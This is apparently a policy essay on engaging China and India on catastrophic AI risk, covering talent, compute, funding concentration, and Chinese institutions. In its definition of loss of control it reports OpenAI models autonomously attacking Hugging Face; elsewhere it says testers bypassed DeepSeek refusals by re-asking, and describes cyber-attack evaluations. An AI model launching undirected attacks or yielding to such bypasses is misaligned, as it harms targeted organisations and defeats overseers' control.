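# Engaging China and India on global catastrophic risk and AI safety

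## What engagement means and why these two countries matter

Engaging China and India on global catastrophic risk means working with people and institutions in both countries to build protections against worldwide disasters, chiefly uncontrolled AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The two countries have about a third of the world's people, and both have nuclear weapons and growing AI industries. Yet most of the philanthropic money for reducing these risks, and much of the policy work, is in a few English-speaking countries.

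### Terms

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. One example is a terrorist group using an AI model to help design a pathogen that kills a tenth of the world's people. An *existential risk* is a global catastrophic risk that threatens extinction or permanent collapse. The same pathogen would be an existential catastrophe if it left no survivors or too few to rebuild.

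*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among public models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and several have based theirs on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. South Korea's rules and a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, both set a threshold near 10²⁶ operations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

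*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Only partial cases have occurred so far. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's article *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, OpenAI's models set about hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the attack, and Hugging Face needed real effort to repel it.

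An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially of dangerous abilities. For one called "The Last Ones", the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack on it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gives a model a foothold in the network and counts how many steps it completes alone.

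An *open-weight model*, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the benefits and risks of releasing models this way. Users can run them privately and cheaply, and some safety research needs access to the parameters. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can never recall the copies.

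The UK's AISI is the standard example of an *AI safety institute*, a state-backed body that tests models and develops methods for measuring their risks. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). China and India each have a looser equivalent, a network of existing institutions.

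*Verification* is the technical or legal means of checking that another party is keeping an agreement. For example, if two governments promised to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could verify that promise by visiting data centres and comparing the chips' usage records with the reports.

### What counts as engagement

The simplest form of engagement is a grant, such as a foundation paying a university group in Beijing or Bengaluru to study how to test models. Joint research goes further, because two teams must agree on a method and share results, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. In unofficial dialogue (Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials attend in a private capacity), scientists and former officials talk without binding their governments. Official talks (Track 1) involve governments and can produce texts such as the declaration of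 the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, in which the United States, China and others acknowledged concerns about loss of control. Shared standards are common rules, such as one definition of a serious AI incident and one deadline for reporting it. Emergency communication is a line that officials can use during an incident. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up.

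A private funder can pay directly for grants, research and unofficial dialogue. It can influence official talks, standards and emergency hotlines only through the people and ideas it has supported.

Engagement doesn't require the parties to like each other or want the same future. The opinion piece on the GCSP website argues that governments with little else in common worry about the same four dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, AI help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. It cites published frameworks, laws and draft bills, but concedes that the legal instruments are often incompatible and that loss of control is the most disputed of the four dangers. Listing the same dangers is a first step, but governments may still disagree about what to do.

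### People and researchers

India has more than 1.4 billion people and China about 1.4 billion, together roughly 35 per cent of humanity, so both have a large stake in any worldwide disaster. Their ability to prevent one depends on other factors, and for AI the most informative is who does the research.

The Economist traced the education of almost 4,000 researchers behind a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. It found that 51 per cent took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, while the American share fell from 20 to 12 per cent. The two countries are closer by place of work, with about 37 per cent of the researchers in Chinese organisations and 32 per cent in American ones. The newspaper cautions that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in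 secretive companies that publish little. The sample therefore probably understates American strength at the frontier.

Many Chinese-born researchers work in the United States, and most of those who settle there stay. Roughly 35 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions hold a Chinese undergraduate degree. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one six years later (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Younger researchers are more likely never to have left China. About a third of the NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China had remained in the country in 2019, compared with 68 per cent in 2025. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that over half of the 356 researchers named on the main papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had never held an affiliation outside China. An organisation that relies on contacts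 in the diaspora will miss many of these younger researchers.

India's position is nearly the reverse, with many graduates but few leading researchers at home. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that India produces more bachelor's graduates in AI-relevant subjects than the United States does, whereas China leads the United States in both bachelor's degrees and doctorates. Yet The Economist counts only 28 top researchers in India, compared with 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States. India's share of top researchers by origin was already falling between 2019 and 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which also defined origin by where researchers earned their first degree.

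### Computing power and the gap between models

China's weak point is computing power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) attributes America's lead in proprietary models partly to its advantage in computing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a scholar at the research organisation GovAI, judges that China remains far behind in the advanced chips and memory that matter most. China's share of the world's computing power would be an unreliable measure of what its companies can use, because they have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Department of Commerce has recently moved to restrict this practice.

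The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026. Epoch's estimates are eleven times as large for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and 86 times as large for xAI's Grok 4, though it marks both American figures as speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K2.5 reached 148 and GPT-5 150. If the estimates hold, Moonshot came close to a five-month-old American flagship with a small fraction of the computing. Kimi K2.5 also used only about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which regulators want to start paying attention, so a rule based only on that threshold would not have covered it.

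How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, using data to about the end of 2025, and found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. This second estimate compares types of release rather than countries, but it is a rough guide to China's lag because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores just under 152, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.

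AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also tested the models on simulated networks such as "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. It warns that the result can't be used to judge other abilities, or to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber skill that two closed American models made in April 2026.

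Later evidence suggests a wider gap. In the joint British and American tests, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, meaning that they could run code of their choice on the target. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the general lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American ones block distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model then scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap partly due to a change in the index's method.

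In the same month, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence reached almost the opposite conclusion, finding that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 per cent, a record low (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). He used one benchmark, LiveBench, on which the leading American model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. When the strongest models all score above 80, a test can show little difference between them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It is reasonable to assume a lag of four to nine months, with the upper half of that range more likely for the hardest tasks.

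### Why China and India call for different work

Even with a lag of that size, Chinese developers could cause a frontier AI accident. They could lose control of a system in their own data centres, or release a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw. AISI judged that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it is told to and given initial access. The safeguards on the other Chinese models barely hindered AISI's testers. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, they simply asked again. Chinese companies and regulators can therefore prevent such accidents directly, by testing models before release or holding some back.

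If American companies are months ahead, the first accident with any new ability will probably happen in America. That is a good reason to focus effort there to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, but a weaker one for misuse, since an ability that American companies keep behind safeguards may be free to download within a year. China also affects how cautious America is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that much of the fear is based on poor information, which would make an accurate picture of Chinese AI useful in itself.

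India, unlike China, cannot build frontier models. Only the United States and China can, and Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) describes most other countries as "AI takers". India's influence comes from its market, its engineers and its diplomacy. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's IndiaAI Mission and helped to organise the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, wanted frontier companies to share data with governments on how people use their models. India's large number of users gives that request some weight, though Singh described the agreement as a work in progress. He also spoke of India providing AI services to the whole world, which would give Indian engineers control over how these systems are installed and supervised in many foreign organisations. At the summit, India presented itself as the voice of developing countries, most of which care more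 about access to AI than about catastrophic risk.

India is also exposed to weak safeguards in models developed abroad. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for a comparable American model, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50. Cost-conscious Indian firms have good reason to choose the cheaper open models, and would then be using models with weak safeguards.

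Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School doubts that an AI superpower has any incentive to discuss national security with countries far from the frontier. She and her co-authors have proposed two tracks: a small group of leading countries and companies for the safety of advanced AI, and a wider forum on how the technology can serve the public. This division suits talks about a specific model's dangerous behaviour, but it suits incident reporting or purchasing rules less well, because those work only if the countries that use the models take part.

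### Obstacles

Anyone who attempts this work faces institutional, political and informational obstacles. Institutionally, bodies with similar names do different jobs. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China's network, CnAISDA, mainly represented the country abroad, did not appear to be set up to test models itself, and had an unclear relationship to the government. Politically, they point to hawkish attitudes in both Washington and Beijing and to Chinese leaders' preference for growth. In India, Singh acknowledged the risks but said that "the worst has not come true". Outsiders also often lack the information to tell what is happening. Singer and colleagues could not always establish the quality of Chinese safety tests, and Qian finds that foreign observers regularly mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for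 achievements.

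## Why money and attention are concentrated in English-speaking countries, and whether to change that

Few of the people who fund or do work on catastrophic risk live in China or India, which is one reason outsiders know so little about either country. Some of the reasons for this imbalance are good, so whether a funder should try to change it depends partly on how it arose.

### How strong the concentration is

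The nearest thing to a census is a survey of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the private effort to reduce catastrophic risk grew out of this movement. According to Siobhan Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, roughly 1,850 people responded in 2024. Of these, 34.4 per cent lived in the United States and 13.5 per cent in Britain. Adding Canada and Australia brings the total for the four English-speaking countries to about 57 per cent.

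Low- and middle-income countries supplied about 7 per cent of respondents, and about half of those lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. India and China therefore had at most about 65 respondents between them, fewer than the Netherlands. The survey gives only a rough picture, because people choose whether to answer and local organisers can increase the number of responses. Estonia, with little more than a million people, supplied 1.9 per cent of respondents. Many respondents also care more about global poverty than about catastrophic risk.

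Money comes from even fewer places. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, lists eleven funders, none of them Chinese or Indian. Their gifts to AI safety in 2025 add up to about $550 million, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Many of the figures are the compiler's best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The compiler expects Coefficient Giving to spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of the total would still fall from nearly three-quarters to a little over half, because the OpenAI Foundation and other donors also plan to spend much more.

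Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to publish totals by recipient country, but individual grants give an idea of the pattern. It granted $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together, to support work on AI policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses*. That is about 0.3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025 alone. It also made an early grant of $100,000 over two years to the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, to begin learning how policy works in India and China (Longterm Wiki's entry *Brookings Institution* reproduces the explanation). Manifund, a platform for small grants, lists $12,000 in April 2025 for an AI governance exchange with a focus on China.

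The Safe AI Forum and Brookings are both American organisations, so a table of grants by recipient country would count their grants as American and understate the attention China gets. But it would correctly show where the salaries are paid and whose staff gain the experience.

India receives larger sums for other purposes. In September 2025 the same funder recommended $1.3 million over two years for the Air Pollution Action Group to extend an anti-pollution programme to more Indian cities, according to Longterm Wiki's entry *Air Pollution Action Group*. The funder can evidently find, vet and pay an Indian organisation for public health work.

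Counts of people and organisations are rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, though it could not confirm that every company listed has a safety mission. *China-related AI safety and governance*, from the effective altruist careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, guesses that only about 100 people worldwide were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West in 2021.

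Published research is much less concentrated in English-speaking countries. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, which counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, China ranks second to the United States, and India has almost as many articles as Britain.

| Country of at least one author's organisation | Articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of a smaller, heavily cited set |
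|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 16% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 2% |

### What the figures leave out

Chinese state money is the largest omission. Tsinghua University produced 588 of the articles in that count, second only to Carnegie Mellon University, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced 494. Both are state institutions, and philanthropic figures include almost none of their spending. 80,000 Hours, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the Chinese government's spending on AI research and development at the same order of magnitude as the American government's. This covers all AI research, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share that goes to safety, which could be very small.

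Philanthropic totals also omit what the American and British governments spend on their testing institutes, and what AI companies everywhere pay their safety staff. Adding all public and corporate money would probably make China look less neglected, but it might make little difference to the picture for India, whose safety institute is new.

The publication count, by contrast, includes too much. If 11,829 American articles are 21 per cent of the total, the world produced about 56,000 in six years, or more than 9,000 a year, which is more than a field of 1,100 people could have written. The Observatory must be counting many articles that a donor worried about extinction would not regard as safety research, including some of the Chinese and Indian ones. The count also leaves out everything published in Chinese.

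### How the imbalance arose

Most private funding for this work comes from a few fortunes, most of them made in American technology. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When one organisation supplies most of a field's money, whatever its staff overlook is likely to go unfunded, and Coefficient Giving says that other donors can correct its blind spots. The shortage of funding in China is partly a general one across philanthropy. The Center for Global Development found that the number of philanthropic donors of all kinds had fallen there, as it had in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, while more donors were entering fragile states.

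The early organisations grew up around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the survey still reflects this. London and the Bay Area have more respondents than any other cities, and 72 per cent of respondents in Oxford rated themselves in the highest category of engagement, compared with 25 per cent of those outside Europe and the United States. About a third of respondents living in Britain came from another country, so the old centres also attract people who might otherwise have started something at home.

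Nearness to the leading AI companies reinforces this concentration but can't fully explain it. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, written by Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse for 80,000 Hours in 2018, ranked China just behind the United States and Britain among the countries likely to shape advanced AI. It counted Britain only because DeepMind had its headquarters in London. If donors chose where to give only by where the laboratories were, they would have turned to Beijing and Hangzhou after California and London.

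Language is an obvious barrier in China. Most writing on effective altruism is in English, and Todd and Tse note that Chinese takes an English speaker about four times as long to learn as most European languages. In 2013, more than three times as many American students were studying French as Chinese. But language does little to explain why few people in India answered the survey, since a very large number of educated people there work in English.

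Grant-makers' reliance on people they know probably explains more. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and has about 70 staff working on AI safety. That works out at almost $6 million of grants per employee in 2025, and perhaps $14 million in 2026. An employee with that much to give away can assess a group run by a former colleague in an afternoon of phone calls, but might need weeks to assess an unknown institute in Chengdu or Hyderabad for a smaller grant. 80,000 Hours reported that Western organisations struggled to find anyone who understood their way of thinking and also knew the relevant Chinese experts.

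Both countries also restrict foreign money, India through the FCRA and China through its Overseas NGO law. These laws raise the cost of every grant, but the air-pollution money shows that India's does not block all foreign funding. American politics also deters work with China, because people who spend long periods there may find it harder to get a security clearance, and the United States has placed trade restrictions on several Chinese organisations that do safety work, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

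The Indian and Chinese governments have also given local donors little encouragement to worry about extinction, since Indian officials care most about access to AI and development, and Chinese leaders about growth. Effective altruists surveyed in different regions, however, ranked causes in much the same order, and those in the United States rated AI risk lower than those in Britain and the rest of Europe did. The location of the money therefore depends more on where rich donors live than on where people are most worried.

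India has English speakers and recipients whom the same funder already pays, yet, like China, it is nearly absent from the figures. This suggests that donors and their personal networks are the main cause in both countries, with language and political suspicion adding to it in China. India's distance from the AI frontier probably also counted against it. In China, another cause is that some of the people best placed to expand there decided against it.

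### The advice of 2018 and its revision

Todd and Tse thought Western organisations' lack of understanding of China was a more serious problem than a lack of money. They recommended that effective altruists train specialists. Within a few years, they wanted at least ten people who had each spent three or more years studying the relevant subjects or living in China, with about four of them concentrating on AI. They thought 30 or more people would have to try the career seriously to reach that number.

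Todd and Tse advised against broad outreach, meaning public efforts to convert people in China to effective altruism. They mainly feared what they called lock-in. First impressions are hard to change, and old articles and websites stay online. 80,000 Hours had already seen this at home. Many people there still believed that it mainly urged graduates to earn a lot and give it away, years after it had stopped thinking that this was usually the best course. A mistake could do more harm in China, because the government is wary of private groups that seek change from below and might blacklist an organisation. Todd and Tse regarded blacklisting as almost irreversible.

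They also feared bad translation. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, for example, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. The name also sounded foreign, and like a political ideology. One possible term for existential risk was very close to the name of a computer game. The English materials focused on giving to charities in Africa, although Chinese donors seldom give abroad. Todd and Tse suggested that a Chinese writer might start with Mozi, a philosopher from about 400 BCE who wrote about concern for all people, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

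The evidence for these harms is thin. The translations and 80,000 Hours' own mistakes in Britain and America are real, but the guide names no organisation that Beijing had blacklisted for spreading such ideas. Still, a permanent loss can be worth avoiding even if it is unlikely, and a funder loses little by not running a publicity campaign. The advice is also no reason to refuse a grant to a Chinese laboratory that tests models, and Todd and Tse themselves wanted a small number of strong connections with Chinese experts.

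Todd and Tse's reasoning was weaker on India. They ranked it below China because it was much less likely to lead in new technology, which was and still is a fair judgement. They added that India's many English speakers could already fill the gap in knowledge, but those speakers' ability to explain India to foreigners doesn't mean that any of them work on catastrophic risk. Todd and Tse did call expertise on India under-explored and thought it could be very valuable for some people.

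80,000 Hours has edited the guide since then and kept the advice against outreach. In 2018 Todd and Tse knew of no Chinese organisation that worked explicitly on long-term AI safety, but the later companion review, which 80,000 Hours was still updating in 2026, recommends six academic laboratories or research groups in China that do safety work, as well as think tanks and companies.

The dangers that 80,000 Hours stresses have also changed. It now warns that one person acting alone and mistakenly could damage the whole effort, and that someone who joins a Chinese company to make its models safer could end up making them more capable and speeding up the race. It expects the typical person on this path to have little effect, but recommends the path to people who suit it because a few could have a very large effect. Those few would need to be in the right position when a decision comes up, judge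 it well, and find a problem that is both serious and still open to influence.

### Whether the concentration is a mistake

The simplest argument for spreading money and attention more widely is that the field must be missing good candidates. It has about 1,100 people and recruits largely through English-speaking networks, yet half of the leading researchers whom The Economist traced took their first degree in China. In India, the missed candidates will mostly be junior. Indian articles on AI safety have multiplied since 2019, but other researchers cite them about a quarter as often as American ones, and few leading researchers work in the country. A funder there would get more from supporting doctoral places and supervision than from trying to hire established scientists.

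Missing perspectives are harder to measure, but they affect decisions. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, has observed that Western coverage of AI quickly appears in Chinese, while little Chinese coverage appears in English. A Washington policy group with no Chinese speakers on staff may therefore know less about its Chinese counterpart than the counterpart knows about it. Qian's conversations about how large an American lead would be enough suggest that such ignorance can affect important judgments.

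Legitimacy is also a concern, because a few American donors are paying for much of the thinking about which risks the whole world should accept. People in Delhi or Beijing can reasonably ask who chose those donors. More American grants won't settle that, since ministers may well see an Indian institute funded from California as a Californian institute. The best response is to find Indian and Chinese donors, or to have local public bodies pay for part of the work.

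One argument for keeping money and attention concentrated in English-speaking countries is that the people who decide whether to release or pause the most capable models live mainly in California. Someone who can talk to them, or to the officials in Washington who regulate them, may affect the outcome within weeks, and a researcher in Bengaluru seldom has that opportunity. The harms that 80,000 Hours fears are also harder to notice from far away, and a foreign funder may be the last to learn that its grant has embarrassed someone.

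Funders are unsure which policies to support even in their own countries. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. A donor who can't tell whether a policy helps in a country it knows well should be cautious about promoting one elsewhere. But answering Open Philanthropy's question requires knowing how strict the other states' standards are, which is a reason to pay people to find out.

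These arguments justify spending more near the laboratories than elsewhere. Putting numbers on the trade-off helps a funder decide how much more.

### A worked illustration of marginal value

*The figures in this illustration are invented. They show how the reasoning works and are not estimates for any country.*

Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending in a country does the same amount of good. If *I* is the country's influence (the share of the total risk that decisions there could affect), *T* is its tractability (how readily money improves those decisions) and *S* is existing spending, then

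value = *I* × *T* × ln *S*, and the value of one more dollar = *I* × *T* ÷ *S*.

Country A has an influence of 0.60 and already receives $200 million, while Country B has an influence of 0.05 and receives $2 million. Leaving tractability aside, another million dollars is worth 0.60 ÷ 200 = 0.003 in A and 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025 in B. Since 0.003 is 12 per cent of 0.025, the next dollar does more good in B as long as B's tractability is more than 12 per cent of A's, even though B has only one-twelfth of A's influence.

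The result is sensitive to the inputs for B.

| Change from the starting case | B wins if its tractability, compared with A's, exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A's spending is $400m | 6% |
| B's influence is 0.01 | 60% |
| B's spending is $20m | 120% |
| B's influence is 0.20 and its spending $20m | 30% |
| B's influence is 0.01 and its spending $20m | 600% |

If B has $18 million more in funding than the donor knew about, perhaps from the state, that is enough to reverse the answer, unless B is easier to work in than A.

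Even when extra money would do more good in B, that advantage would end after a fairly small increase in B's funding, so the argument supports a few good grants rather than moving the whole field abroad. Under these assumptions, money is best divided in proportion to influence multiplied by tractability. If the two countries were equally tractable, B should have 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 8 per cent, of the combined $202 million. That is $15.5 million, which is $13.5 million more than it has now. If B were half as tractable, it should get only about $6 million more.

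The formula makes the first dollars spent in a country with no existing funding look almost infinitely valuable, but a real programme needs a lawyer, a translator and a competent local partner before it achieves anything. It also assumes that money always helps. If a clumsy project does net harm, its tractability is negative, and a lack of other funding can't make it worthwhile. Finally, the formula treats the two countries as separate, although better information about Chinese AI might change decisions in Washington.

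Philanthropic spending is the only real input that is even roughly known, and only for the world as a whole. Nobody has measured influence or tractability in China or India. For China, the most important unknown is existing spending. Its influence must be considerable, but the state may already be paying for much of the work that a foreign donor has in mind. India probably has little existing spending on catastrophic AI risk, so the most important unknown there is its influence. Before making a large grant, a funder should find out what Chinese public money already covers, or which Indian decisions could change the risk.

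## Finding counterparts in China

Most Chinese organisations that work on AI safety belong to the state or depend on its money, so a funder who wants to know what the state already pays for has to ask them. These organisations differ greatly in what they can decide. Foreign foundations seldom meet the officials who can keep an AI service off the market, and the professors they do meet can only advise.

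### Who can do what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet, is the closest thing China has to an AI regulator. It answers to a Communist Party commission under President Xi Jinping. The ministries of foreign affairs, commerce, science and industry answer to the State Council, China's cabinet.

| Body | What it can decide | Whom it answers to | What a foreign partner can realistically ask |
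|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in negotiations | State Council and Party leadership | An official meeting, but no technical promises |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export licences for goods and technology | State Council | Whether a joint project needs a licence |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State research programmes, research ethics | State Council | Support for joint research |
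| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, industry standards | State Council | Contact with its research institutes |
| CAC | Which generative AI services may open to the public | A Party commission | A hearing for comments on draft rules |
| TC260 | The text of cybersecurity and AI safety standards | The national standards administration, with guidance from the CAC | Comments on drafts, best sent through a member |
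| CnAISDA | Whom it invites and sends to meetings | Unclear | Introductions and closed-door meetings |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Its own tests and benchmarks | MIIT | A comparison of test methods |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its own research and models | State funders, mainly in Shanghai | Joint tests and papers |
| Tsinghua University's institutes | Their own research and advice | The university and the education ministry | Dialogues, joint papers, a sense of official thinking |
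| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Their own research and tests | Mainly the city of Beijing | Technical exchange, after a check on American trade restrictions |
| Concordia AI | Its own research and events | Its own management, under Chinese law | Introductions, explanations, joint reports |
| AI companies | Testing, safeguards, release of weights | Their owners, and the CAC for public services | Talks between safety staff, publication of test results |

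The CAC's power comes from registration, because a company needs its clearance before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. A foreign foundation has almost no way to influence those decisions directly, but it has a better chance of influencing standards. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks.

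TC260 also gives outsiders many possible allies. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in May 2026 as part of its AI safety working group to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A foreign laboratory with a good test of whether an AI agent obeys a stop command, for example, could persuade one of those organisations to propose the test to TC260.

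CAICT is probably the most useful state body for work on testing. It belongs to MIIT, and its president and MIIT officials attend the plenary meetings of the AI Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese AI companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 CAICT added what it calls frontier safety to its benchmark, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Companies can register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT's staff work for an industry ministry, and the foreword to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) presents safety as something industry needs to grow well. A proposal that makes testing cheaper for companies will suit CAICT better than one that calls for fewer models.

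Concordia AI is the easiest Chinese organisation for a foreigner to approach. Brian Tse, who co-wrote the 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours, founded it in Beijing. It publishes in English, tests models and holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai. It cannot make commitments on behalf of the government or any company. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety also comes from Concordia's newsletter, including a good part of the evidence below. A funder who relies on Concordia both to recommend a partner and to assess that partner has only one source.

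Companies make the decisions that most affect the risk of an accident. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and kept its strongest hacking features for vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia said this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay gave defenders time to fix weaknesses, though Z.ai conceded it could not control later modifications, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A foreign safety team could usefully ask Z.ai how it chose the length of the delay and what result would have made it keep the weights private.

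### How CnAISDA came about

Foreign governments looking for China's equivalent of their own institutes will usually be directed to CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2021 a committee advising the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who also advises the State Council, chaired the committee.

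When Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, some of these experts wanted a Chinese one. Several said so on a panel at BAAI's conference in June 2024. A month later the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting on economic and social policy, set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system but did not specify which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The network that eventually formed could include the rival groups, so the government did not have to choose among them.

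Its founders launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, and they had a diplomatic reason to have something ready by then. The existing institutes had formed an international network without China, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out, and nobody knew whether China would join their tests.

The people behind CnAISDA are more impressive than its powers. They include Xue; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, does not appear on its website but wrote a newspaper article about its launch. All four were influential before CnAISDA existed, and Singer and colleagues expect it to have an effect mainly by raising the standing of such people and their institutions.

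CnAISDA leaves any testing of models to members such as CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, while the British institute uses its own staff. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. But it shares the British institute's original interest in catastrophic risk, which the French and Indian governments did not mention when they announced their own institutes.

Singer and colleagues doubted that CnAISDA had much influence in China. As of June 2025, they saw no sign that its diplomacy had led to strict testing of Chinese frontier models, and they thought the Party might support it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. They were also puzzled by one member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT body with little background in AI. It might be there to provide administrative help or to defend industry's interests.

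CnAISDA has kept meeting since then, and at WAIC in July 2026 it held a closed-door dialogue on evaluation, standards and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Such meetings are useful to a foreign institute looking for contacts, but requests for test results should go to CnAISDA's members.

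### Binding rules

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States does, but few of them concern catastrophe. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to assess their services, and Singer and colleagues describe those assessments as aimed mainly at politically sensitive content. Another regulation on deepfakes requires conspicuous labels on synthetic content.

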